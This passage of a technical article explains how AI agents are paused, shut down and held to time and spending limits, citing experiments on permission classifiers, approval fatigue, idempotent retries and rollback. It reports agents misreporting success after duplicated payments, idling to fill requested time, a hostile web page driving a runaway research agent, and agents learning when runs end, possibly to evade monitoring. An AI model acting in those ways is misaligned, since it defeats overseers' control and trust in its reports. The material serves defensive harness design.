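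The pause works only if someone is there to answer. Developers can also run Claude Code non-interactively, from a script, with no screen for approval requests. Anthropic's March article said that such a run would end when it reached the threshold. The current documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, unless the developer has supplied a tool to answer permission requests.

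Each refusal still protects the user, but an agent that keeps trying has more chances to find an action that the classifier wrongly allows. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed in 43% of cases after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier would probably block a near-copy for the same reason, and Anthropic now uses a newer model. But the risk is still a good reason to end an unattended run after several refusals. The developer's own harness can count the refusals and stop the run.

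Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) warned that approval steps can fail when developers implement the control logic incorrectly. A developer can check for this by running the agent on a harmless task that the classifier will refuse, with nobody available to approve it, and seeing whether the run stops. The test is worth repeating after each update because the behavior Anthropic documents has already changed once.

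A refusal counter measures only what the classifier catches. If an agent misunderstands its task and does damage with actions that all look permissible, the count stays at zero.

### Watch Mode

OpenAI's Operator was an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a presence timer called Watch Mode, which paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. It applied on certain websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. The user could resume the work after returning. The description doesn't include the length of inactivity that triggered a pause.

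OpenAI had tested Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. It found 13 errors, five of them possibly severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI says asking the user to confirm important actions reduced the risk by about 90%. Watch Mode was an additional safeguard, and its separate effect is unclear. OpenAI (2025) kept Watch Mode on high-risk sites when it moved Operator to a newer model that May.

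This kind of pause prevents unattended work on the sites it covers. If the programmer asked an agent to clear an inbox overnight, the agent would pause soon after they left. That may be right for email, but it would be a nuisance when the agent is reading documentation, so it makes sense to apply the timer only to risky activities. An unattended agent could also draft emails overnight and leave them for someone to send in the morning.

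Inactivity is an imperfect measure of attention. A user may seem absent while reading every step without touching the mouse, or seem present while scrolling during a phone call. Train alerters have the same problem when drivers respond to them by reflex.

### Reauthorization and approval by habit

Watch Mode requires someone to be present all the time, but they don't have to judge the agent's earlier work when they return. The time-out that Shavit and colleagues proposed suits unattended agents better, but the agent can make mistakes for a whole interval between reviews, and the method depends on the person actually reviewing the work.

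There is good reason to doubt that they will. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment to see whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It used 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

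Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% fits the worry that people stop reading requests after they have seen enough of them.

The usual reply is that people would do better with fewer, more informative reviews. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. A plan explains what the agent intends to do and covers many actions. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

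The experiment also suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough. Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. A person who reviews an agent every two hours would avoid the fatigue of answering hundreds of requests, but could still approve a bad run if the screen showed only a positive summary and a "continue" button. No published trial seems to have settled how well scheduled reauthorization works for AI agents.

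A developer can at least make the review easier to do properly. The screen could show which files have changed since the last review, how much the agent has spent, what the classifier blocked, and what the agent plans to do next. The reviewer could then choose the next task instead of pressing "continue". The developer could also occasionally insert a fake dangerous step, as Anthropic did, to test whether reviewers notice.

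### A hold that never expired

A timer that responds to human contact can also fail by counting the wrong kind of contact. GenBrain AI's *The Human Gate That Kept Every Agent Idle for Hours* describes such a failure among the company's own agents. The article also promotes the company's product, but it details the settings and the sequence of events.

The company's watchdog program sent idle agents a message telling them to look for more work. To avoid interrupting a person in the middle of a conversation, the developers made the program send no messages for 15 minutes after any human contact with an agent's terminal. They chose a long pause because they thought it was better for an agent to wait than to interrupt someone.

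The founder usually opened the terminals about every ten minutes, looked at the output for perhaps 30 seconds, and closed them again. Each glance counted as human contact and restarted the hold:

| Minutes from the start | What the founder did | When the hold would end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opened the terminal | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Closed it | 15 minutes |
| 10 | Opened it again | 25 minutes |
| 20 | Opened it again | 35 minutes |

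GenBrain AI's *How a 15-Minute Timeout Made Our Agent Fleet Permanently Idle* describes agents that finished their current tasks and then sat idle for hours, although they had work waiting and every health check reported that they were fine. The founder kept checking on the agents because nothing was happening, which made them more stuck.

Two other faults contributed. An urgent signal was meant to wake an agent when new work arrived, but the same hold applied to it. A script also used the wrong name for a password setting, so some messages between agents never arrived. The hold may not account for all the lost time.

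The developers cut the hold to two minutes and exempted urgent signals from it. They also corrected the script and reduced the interval between reminders to check for work from 15 minutes to five. If glances are ten minutes apart, a two-minute hold leaves about eight minutes in which the program can send a message. GenBrain AI concluded that the hold must be shorter than the time between checks.

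That rule depends on one person's habits. A more anxious founder who looked every minute would block the messages again. Restarting the hold only when someone types a message to the agent would be more reliable. GenBrain AI's articles conflict on whether the program already worked this way. The two accounts of the failure say that a glance was enough to restart the hold, while *The Prompt Watchdog* says that the program checks when a person last typed.

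A timer works only if the right event resets it. In this case the error was wasteful but fairly safe, because the agents did nothing. In a presence timer, the same error would keep an agent running without supervision. Suppose an agent has to pause when nobody has reviewed its work for 15 minutes, but opening its terminal counts as a review. A founder who glanced at the terminal every ten minutes would keep the agent running all day without reading any of its work. To prevent that, the timer should restart only after the reviewer has opened the list of changes and decided what the agent may do next.

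## What happens to unfinished work when an agent is stopped

An agent that stops partway through a job can leave things worse than if it had never started. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is shut down after sending two of five meeting invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three know nothing about. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent set up a fallback before it sends anything, such as a script that tells the invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen.

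Fallbacks get harder to maintain as the agent's work gets more complex. Some may need so much judgment that a second agent has to carry them out, but the first one may have already spent the whole budget. A harness with a $10 limit could stop ordinary work at $9 and keep the last dollar for cleaning up.

### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a company's two million customer records into a new table. It has locked the records so that other programs can't change them during the move. A background job on the database server copies them in 200 batches of 10,000. One sub-agent is rewriting the website to read from the new table, and another deletes old records after the job has copied them. The agent reaches its time limit after 120 batches, and the harness kills its process.

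That may not stop anything else:

- Some locks disappear when the program that took them disconnects. If this one is an entry in a table, it stays until someone removes it, and customers can't update their addresses.
- The background job keeps copying, because it runs on another machine.
- The first sub-agent may publish the new website while up to 800,000 customers are still missing from the new table.
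- The second sub-agent keeps deleting old records, so going back gets harder by the minute.

An orderly stop takes more steps:

1. The harness refuses new tool calls and new sub-agents, and turns off anything scheduled to start later.
2. It tells the background job to stop after the current batch, and kills it if it is still running a minute later.
3. It stops both sub-agents and checks that they have really stopped.
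4. It records the last completed batch, the deleted records and the state of the website.
5. It releases the lock. If it did this earlier, other programs could change records while the job was still copying them.
6. It revokes the agent's access and tells a person what remains to be done.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents under test. A shutdown controller uses records of what each agent has started, which the agents can't edit. It cancels tasks, disables schedules and revokes access, then looks for anything that is still running or could restart. If the records are incomplete, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

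The agent might also have set up a program that starts a new task when the agent's regular signal stops. The controller has to disable that program first, or stopping the agent will trigger it. But a fallback script for the meeting could work the same way, so the controller needs a list of approved fallbacks to leave alone.

### Stopping between actions

The harness lets the current batch finish because stopping between batches is safe. If the job copies each batch in a database transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), even a sudden kill does little harm, because the database discards the partial batch. An action that changes several separate services usually lacks this protection.

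*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover from faults at different moments. Two small open models attempted 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, in 2,880 pairs of runs. Each pair had one normal run and one with a fault. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the main test, a service made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived. Among pairs in which the normal run succeeded, the agents recovered 46.7% of the time.

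Follow-up tests placed the fault at other points. When the connection failed before the change began, the recovery methods did about equally well and caused no duplicates. When the fault came partway through a change with several parts, simple retries and two more careful methods all did badly. A harness should therefore avoid interrupting a change that is under way if it can wait.

The harness also needs a checkpoint to restart from, and checkpoints differ in what they save. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that some coding agents restore their files with Git, the version-control tool, but that this loses any running program and its debugging history. A snapshot of a virtual machine's running programs takes about 0.2 to 2 seconds to save and less than a second to restore, so a harness could take one before each risky action. But a checkpoint of the agent's own machine doesn't cover the customer database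 or the two invitations.

### Locks and credentials that expire

A stopped agent can't release its lock, so engineers often use a lease, which is a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. With a five-minute lease, customers could update their addresses again within five minutes of the agent stopping. A lease is a watchdog timer that withdraws permission instead of restarting anything. The background job has to depend on the same lease, or it will keep copying after the lease expires.

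Leases also face Chandra and Toueg's problem of telling a slow process from a dead one. If the agent's machine freezes for ten minutes, the lease expires and a second agent may take the lock. When the machine recovers, the first agent continues writing. The usual remedy is to number the leases and have the database reject any write with an old number. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, apply a similar idea to the servers that run models. When a user changes an agent's instructions, the old version of the run loses its permission to publish output, even if its results are still arriving.

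Credentials can expire too, but that may not stop a request that a service has already accepted. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between services that check permission when they accept a request and those that check when they carry it out. With the first kind, a transfer accepted at 11:59 can still go through after the credential expires at midnight. Expiry can also hinder cleanup, since reversing a change often takes the same access as making it, so the fallback should have its own credential, limited to the cleanup.

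### When a restart repeats a payment

When a tool call reaches its time limit, the harness stops waiting, but the service may still carry out the request. If the agent was making a payment, retrying could send it twice, and giving up could leave it unsent.

Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a customer's address twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding a $10 credit twice gives the customer $20. To make actions like the credit safe to repeat, engineers attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of acting a second time.

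Keys work only if the service supports them. In the main test by Sah and colleagues, simple retries caused duplicates in 53.3% of trials, and adding keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because the services in just three of the 12 tasks recognized them. Those three tasks had no duplicates. A database migration also avoided duplicates, because the database rejected repeat changes. Even so, simple retries completed only 52% of the migrations that the agents could normally do.

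*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it 0.5% of the time, because they nearly always checked before retrying. But when the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, so the agent often retried and both requests went through. The duplicate rate in these cases was 56%.

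Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on how long a request can take. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the job. If the request is merely slow and still hasn't finished by then, the agent has seen exactly the same things, so it sends the request again too.

Waiting works if delays are short and predictable. When every slow request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got the job done exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84%. When keys were available for every action and the harness attached any that were missing, the rate was 94% and episodes took 1.5 minutes on average. The programmer can't rely on the agent's account either, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had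 duplicated something.

A restart can also stop the keys from working. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 under a new reference number and then crashes. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent generates a different reference number, the bank treats the request as a new payment, and Bob gets $1,000 in total. The duplicate payment happened in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

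That was a small test with one model and a simulated bank, but the cause is general. In Li's episodes the first attempt was still in the conversation, so the agent could reuse its key, whereas restoring the checkpoint erased the key. The harness should therefore create the key itself and store it outside the checkpoint before sending the request. Zheng and colleagues also found that none of the 12 agent toolkits and tools they looked at guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, blocks automatic retries until there is enough evidence of what happened.

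### Undoing finished steps

A compensating action reverses an earlier one, as when an agent cancels a hotel room it has booked. In 1987, database researchers proposed pairing each step of a long job with a compensating action, so that a failed job could be undone step by step.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built this into an ordinary agent toolkit in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their software records every tool call in a log kept outside the model. If a step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, it finds and runs the compensating tool for each earlier step. In one test, an agent had to book three flights, but the third booking always failed and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and a plain LangGraph agent succeeded in none. An earlier system called SagaLLM, in which a model plans the whole job and its recovery,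 succeeded in one. With a stronger model, all three failed every time, so these results are weak evidence about which method is best.

Recovery needs its own hard limit. In another of these tests, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits, and it went through ten rounds of planning, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. RAC has a different weakness. If it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original action as having no lasting effect, which is wrong for a sent email.

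It is safer to delay actions that can't be undone. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort an agent's actions into three main types:

- Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job fails.
- It holds back some local changes, such as changes to data in the computer's memory, and applies them only if the job succeeds.
- It also holds back irreversible actions, such as emails, until the job is ready to be made final.

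They tested this on jobs that failed or were called off before the email should have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email labelled as the wrong type | 300 |

Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails, but needed more code for each tool. In a separate test on 30 customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% cleanly, about the same as restoring checkpoints (53%), while the other methods completed 0% to 7%. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore that it prevents unwanted emails.

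Atomix could hold all five meeting invitations until the agent had checked everyone's calendar. But it would still have to send them one at a time, so a crash after the second would leave the same two people expecting a meeting. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software outside the receiving services can't prevent this, so the fallback script is still useful.

Undoing work is also harder when others have already built on it. If a customer has changed their address in the new table, deleting that table loses the change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists the similar case of several agents working at once as an open problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes.

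### Resuming after a pause

Suppose the migration pauses at three in the morning and the programmer resumes it at nine. The lock was released, so customers have been changing their records for six hours, and some of the copies in the new table are out of date. If the agent simply continues with batch 121, the changes to earlier records will be missing from the new table.

An agent may not notice on its own that its surroundings have changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user changed the request partway through, and even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. An agent could easily make the same mistake when its surroundings change, particularly if the harness has also summarized the early part of the conversation.

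The harness can check for changes before the model acts. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, compares a restored environment with the saved one, using database values, tool outputs and fingerprints of the data. The model can act only if the two environments match. For the migration, the harness could list the records that have changed since three o'clock and copy those again first.

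Permissions may also be out of date. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), an agent must pause when it loses contact with the system that authorizes its actions. When it reconnects, it may continue if the rules for its task haven't changed, but must redo any work affected by a change. Zhu and colleagues point out that idempotency keys can also expire during a pause, so a retry that was safe earlier may create a second payment.

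Restoring a checkpoint can bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. An employee then rewinds the agent to just before the deletion and has it use the same approval to delete a different customer's data. The reuse worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

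A budget counter can go backwards in the same way. Suppose a run has a $10 limit, and the harness saves a checkpoint, including the counter, when the agent has spent $6. Each time the harness restores that checkpoint, the agent can spend another $4. After *r* restarts, total spending can reach

10 + 4r

dollars, which is $50 after ten restarts. If every restart sets the counter to zero, the total can reach 10(1 + *r*), or $110. Without a limit on restarts, neither total has an upper bound. The harness should keep the counter outside the checkpoint, for example at a gateway, so that restoring the agent's state doesn't restore its money.

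### When stopping does more harm

Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency, where shutting it down could do more harm than letting it continue. Less dramatic cases are probably much more common. Suppose the migration agent has to take the website offline for two minutes to switch tables, but reaches its time limit one minute in. If it stops there, the site stays offline until morning.

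The harness could allow a grace period, such as five more minutes to finish the switch, and then kill the agent. The developer should decide in advance which steps qualify, because an agent might label every step as critical if it could choose. An even better approach is to check the time left before the switch and start only if there is enough to complete it and, if necessary, reverse it.

Another option is to stop only the part of the work that has gone wrong. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through may have no reason to delay an unrelated invoice. Zhu and colleagues built a system that blocks any action that could do harm in at least one situation consistent with the evidence, and allows the rest. In 58 pairs of simulated runs, agents given both the evidence and a planning program's advice on what to do next completed 30 tasks with proof that the work was done safely,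 while agents given only the evidence completed nine. However, the planner had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which a real harness would rarely have. In a separate test without language models, the planner completed no more tasks than simpler rules did.

When an outside service fails, AWS recommends switching first to an equivalent tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person, while telling users if quality has dropped. It also suggests causing failures on purpose every quarter, outside the live system, to check that recovery works. These tests would be a good time to try the fallback scripts, which otherwise run only during real failures.

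The harness can also leave the agent running with fewer permissions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, includes a scenario that shows what this mode could allow. After an interruption, the agent may check the state of the work, cancel queued tasks, save a checkpoint, write a report and ask to resume. It may not make further changes, publish results or resume without clearance. In this mode, the migration agent could identify the missing records and have a report ready by morning.

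The harness should still stop the background job and release the lock before it switches the agent to this mode, because taking away the agent's write access does neither. A read-only agent still costs money, so it needs a spending limit. If it can reach the internet, it could still send customers' data to the wrong place, so the harness should also restrict its network access.

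## Experiments on agents working under budgets and deadlines

A five-minute grace period is useful only if the agent can finish its work in five minutes. Experiments in 2026 tested whether agents can keep to a set time or budget, and the results differ widely between models. Other experiments give some idea of how much good work a limit cuts off, and whether limits stop an agent that someone has deliberately made to run out of control.

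### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a set period. The tasks came from 18 existing test sets and ranged from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. Each agent did each task three times, starting afresh with a different requested time for each run. Each requested time was typically four times the last, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours.

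The researchers added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for the full period and do its best in that time. The agent could run past the end of the period, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the longest time requested for that task. It could look at a clock but had no access to the timer that recorded its running time.

| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Early | Late | Typical error |
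|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |

The typical error is the average factor by which the running time was longer or shorter than requested. On a one-hour request, Fable's typical error of 2.86 would mean stopping after either 21 minutes or 2 hours and 52 minutes.

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 5 times for Sol and 12 times for Astra. Fable adjusted its working time to the request better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150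 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

The harness made much less difference than the model. On 34 of the tasks, the researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Fable was on time in 1 of 98 runs in Codex and 5 of 98 in Claude Code. Astra did worse in Claude Code than in Codex, but still followed the requests far more closely than Fable did in either harness.

Fable sometimes did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and counted the time from that check. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. A hard limit of 75 seconds would have ended that run before the first check.

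The agents were asked to fill a set period, so the results don't directly show how well agents finish by a deadline. But they do suggest that developers need a limit in the harness even if the prompt says something like "work for an hour", and that they should leave a margin between the two. Astra's overruns were usually small, so a developer might ask it to work for 50 minutes and set the hard limit at 60, but Fable's typical error was too large for any sensible margin to cover.

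### Filling the time

An agent can also finish on time without working for the whole period. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that needed tools. In 11 of them, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that made it wait. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs.

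A silence timer might stop an agent that is waiting like this, and little would be lost if its results were already in a file. But the harness can't easily distinguish this wait from a slow test. It would be simpler to ask the agent to stop when it has finished and report how long it worked.

Extra time seldom improved the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both on nearly two-thirds of the tasks and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour. A short time limit would therefore have lowered the score substantially on a few tasks without affecting most, but the developer would have to guess which tasks needed longer. Each requested time was run only once, so some of the differences are probably luck.

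### Predicting how long a task will take

A developer might set the limit by asking the agent for an estimate. *AgentTime* tested such estimates by asking each agent to predict how long a task would take it, then running the task separately with no requested time. Each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

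Most forecasts were too high, which makes them safer to use as time limits. Even so, a limit equal to the agent's forecast would have cut off about 17% of Sol's runs, 34% of Astra's and 37% of Fable's. Following a requested time and predicting how long a run will take without one also seem to be separate skills, since Astra's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9.

Agents were much better at working out afterwards how long a run had taken, as long as the record contained time cues such as log timestamps. In a test on 23 tasks, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 when it could use its ordinary tools. After the researchers removed the cues, its error rose to a factor of 5.38, and the other two agents' errors rose to about 2.6. The errors were largest on short questions. When an agent had a tool that reported the elapsed time, its answers were almost exact.

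This may matter for long runs, because a harness that summarizes the conversation could remove the timestamps. The harness could avoid this by giving the agent the elapsed time with every tool result.

### When the agent can see a clock

A clock helps an agent state the time, but the agent may not adjust its plans to it. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics and science questions with a time limit and a tool that reported elapsed time. In the strictest condition, the limit was 75% of the time a model took without a limit, and late answers counted as wrong.

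DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the clock on every question but finished on time only 33% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 43% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.1 checked the clock on 8% of questions and finished 48% on time. These models are older than those in *AgentTime*, and the limits were often only seconds long, but the failure is similar to Fable's.

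Ma and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to keep to time. It first learned from examples in which a larger model had solved problems within various time limits. It then practised with a reward that depended on both the answer and the clock. A late answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer on time earned a small fixed amount. A correct answer on time earned that amount, a reward for being correct, and a bonus proportional to

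sin(π/2 · t/T)

where *t* is the time taken and *T* is the limit. The sine factor is 0.71 at half the limit and 0.99 at 90% of it, so the model gains by using most of its time but has little reason to risk the last few seconds.

| Share of questions finished on time | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| After learning from examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
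| After examples and time-based rewards | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| After examples and ordinary rewards | 33% | 46% | 48% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Ordinary training for correct answers, with no time limit, then removed nearly all of the improvement on AIME and all of it on MATH, a set of easier problems. Such training may be one reason capable models can be bad at meeting deadlines, though this was one experiment on a small model. The fully trained model still missed the time limit on almost half of the questions, so it needed a hard limit as much as the others did.

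The bonus rewards time used, regardless of what the model did with it, so in principle a model could earn the last part by waiting, much as Astra did in *AgentTime*.

*AgentTime* reviews earlier studies with similar findings. TicToc tested whether agents consider the age of their information when deciding whether to fetch it again, and they kept failing to do so even when they had timestamps. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) varied how much models were told about the deadline during negotiations, and describe the models' adaptation as "fragile" in their title. In a third test, BAGEN, agents must estimate what they still need and warn when a task is unlikely to fit its budget. Such warnings would make a useful soft limit if they were reliable.

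Budgets for tool calls may be easier to follow. In BATS, Liu and colleagues (2026) told agents how many calls they had left. Ma and colleagues describe the method as effective but object that it ignores how long each call takes. If every call takes 50 seconds, a ten-minute limit allows at most 12, however fast the model is.

A time limit can also affect which model is the best choice. Ma and colleagues had models of different sizes play text adventure games against the clock. When the game responded instantly and the models had one to two minutes to play, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size at one of the games because it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number, and the largest one did best. A developer who changes the model or the tools should therefore test the time limit again.

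An agent can also learn more from a visible countdown than its developer intended. *AgentTime* cites a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end, apparently during OpenAI's internal runs. *AgentTime* reports no evidence that the agents in its own experiments slept or stopped early to evade monitoring, but the experiments weren't designed to test for this.

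### Running out of budget with nothing to show

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with a budget they can see. Each agent received a file of 2.6 to 5.6 million items and had to give an answer for every one. In one task, it had to estimate the probability that a language model had written each document. Sending every item to the model would have cost far more than the budget allowed, so the agent had to build something cheaper, such as a small program or a small model of its own.

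Each run had a limit of ten hours and five million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and reused input tokens counted as a tenth of a token each. The agent could check what was left at any time. Its instructions said that the harness would end the run at either limit, so it had to write its answers to a file before then.

Ten models each did three tasks twice, for a total of 60 runs. The token limit stopped 21 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered the file. Four of those eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, a summary of its reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget. It then started a script to label thousands of items with separate calls to the model, and ran out of tokens soon afterwards.

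The script kept using tokens while the model wasn't checking the budget. The harness could prevent this by limiting each script to a share of the tokens and stopping it when that share runs out. The agent would then get another turn, with enough tokens left to write its answers.

To find out what the limit had cost, the researchers repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff. Some results improved greatly:

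| Model and task | Average score with the cutoff | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 |

A score of 0.5 in the detection task is no better than guessing. Each repeat was a fresh run, so luck may explain part of the change.

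However, the cutoff caused only a small part of the overall weakness. With the cutoff, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model could do when it answered items one at a time, compared with 47 without it. Many agents had chosen a poor method. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of one file, missed a notice that there was more, answered those 49 items out of millions, and declared the task complete with almost all of its budget unused.

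The worst losses in this experiment could have been avoided without a bigger budget. If an agent first writes a rough answer for every item and then improves it, it loses only the last improvement when it reaches a hard limit. The harness can encourage this by preventing the agent from using more than, say, half of its tokens until a complete file exists.

### A $300 limit on unsolved mathematics

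Some tasks have no rough answer to save. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, it also had a tool that showed its remaining time and tokens.

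Each run was limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget. At Astra's rate of about $15 an hour, a run would normally have reached the spending limit after roughly 20 hours, long before the time limit.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the limit had been $200 and Astra had worked in the same way, it would have solved nothing in this run. Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups, and Astra solved three more problems:

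| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (also solved in the main test) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (also solved in the main test) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have stopped all of them. But the limit also saved a lot of money. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the main test, and solved two and a half times as many problems. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none of them.

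These figures don't isolate the effect of budget on success, because the setup and the number of attempts changed along with the budget. Costs also varied widely between attempts at the same problem. The agent solved problem 74 every time, but a $100 limit would have stopped the most expensive attempt and not the cheapest.

A run that hit the limit may also have been closer to success than it looked, because an agent can find a correct argument and then spend the rest of its budget writing it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems, so failure under a $300 limit was weak evidence that a problem was out of reach.

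### What a budget does to a misdirected agent

A limit that can stop an agent from solving a hard problem can also stop it from completing a long and harmful project. An agent that has to search for weeks to find a way into a protected system would run out of money, just as it would on an Erdős problem. The limit doesn't prevent harm that costs only a few cents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password.

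The protection also depends on how many runs someone can start. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding within the limit, and each run is independent. After *n* runs, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 runs. Outcomes on some of the Erdős problems did vary from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts can pay off. A limit on the total for a user or a key closes this gap, while a limit on each run leaves it open. An agent that saves its notes can even spread one long project over many short runs.

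A developer therefore can't choose a budget that affects only bad runs. A sensible limit is somewhat above what the intended task needs, which is another reason to set a separate limit for each kind of task.

### A simulated runaway

The security company Forcepoint tested limits on an agent that encounters a hostile web page. As SC Media reported in 2026, a simulated research assistant consulted a source that always returned more "related topics". The assistant had instructions to follow these up, so it kept looking.

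Without a call budget or depth limit, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both, plus a circuit breaker that detects an excessive spread of tasks, it made one call and spent $0.02.

The contrast is less informative than it seems because Forcepoint capped the "unlimited" run at 500 calls and set the price at $0.02 per call, effectively choosing the $10 total in advance. Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the test, said the cost could be orders of magnitude higher without the cap. That is plausible because the work can multiply at every level, as it does with sub-agents, but the test didn't measure it. Forcepoint also simulated the tool lookup and had not seen this attack in real use.

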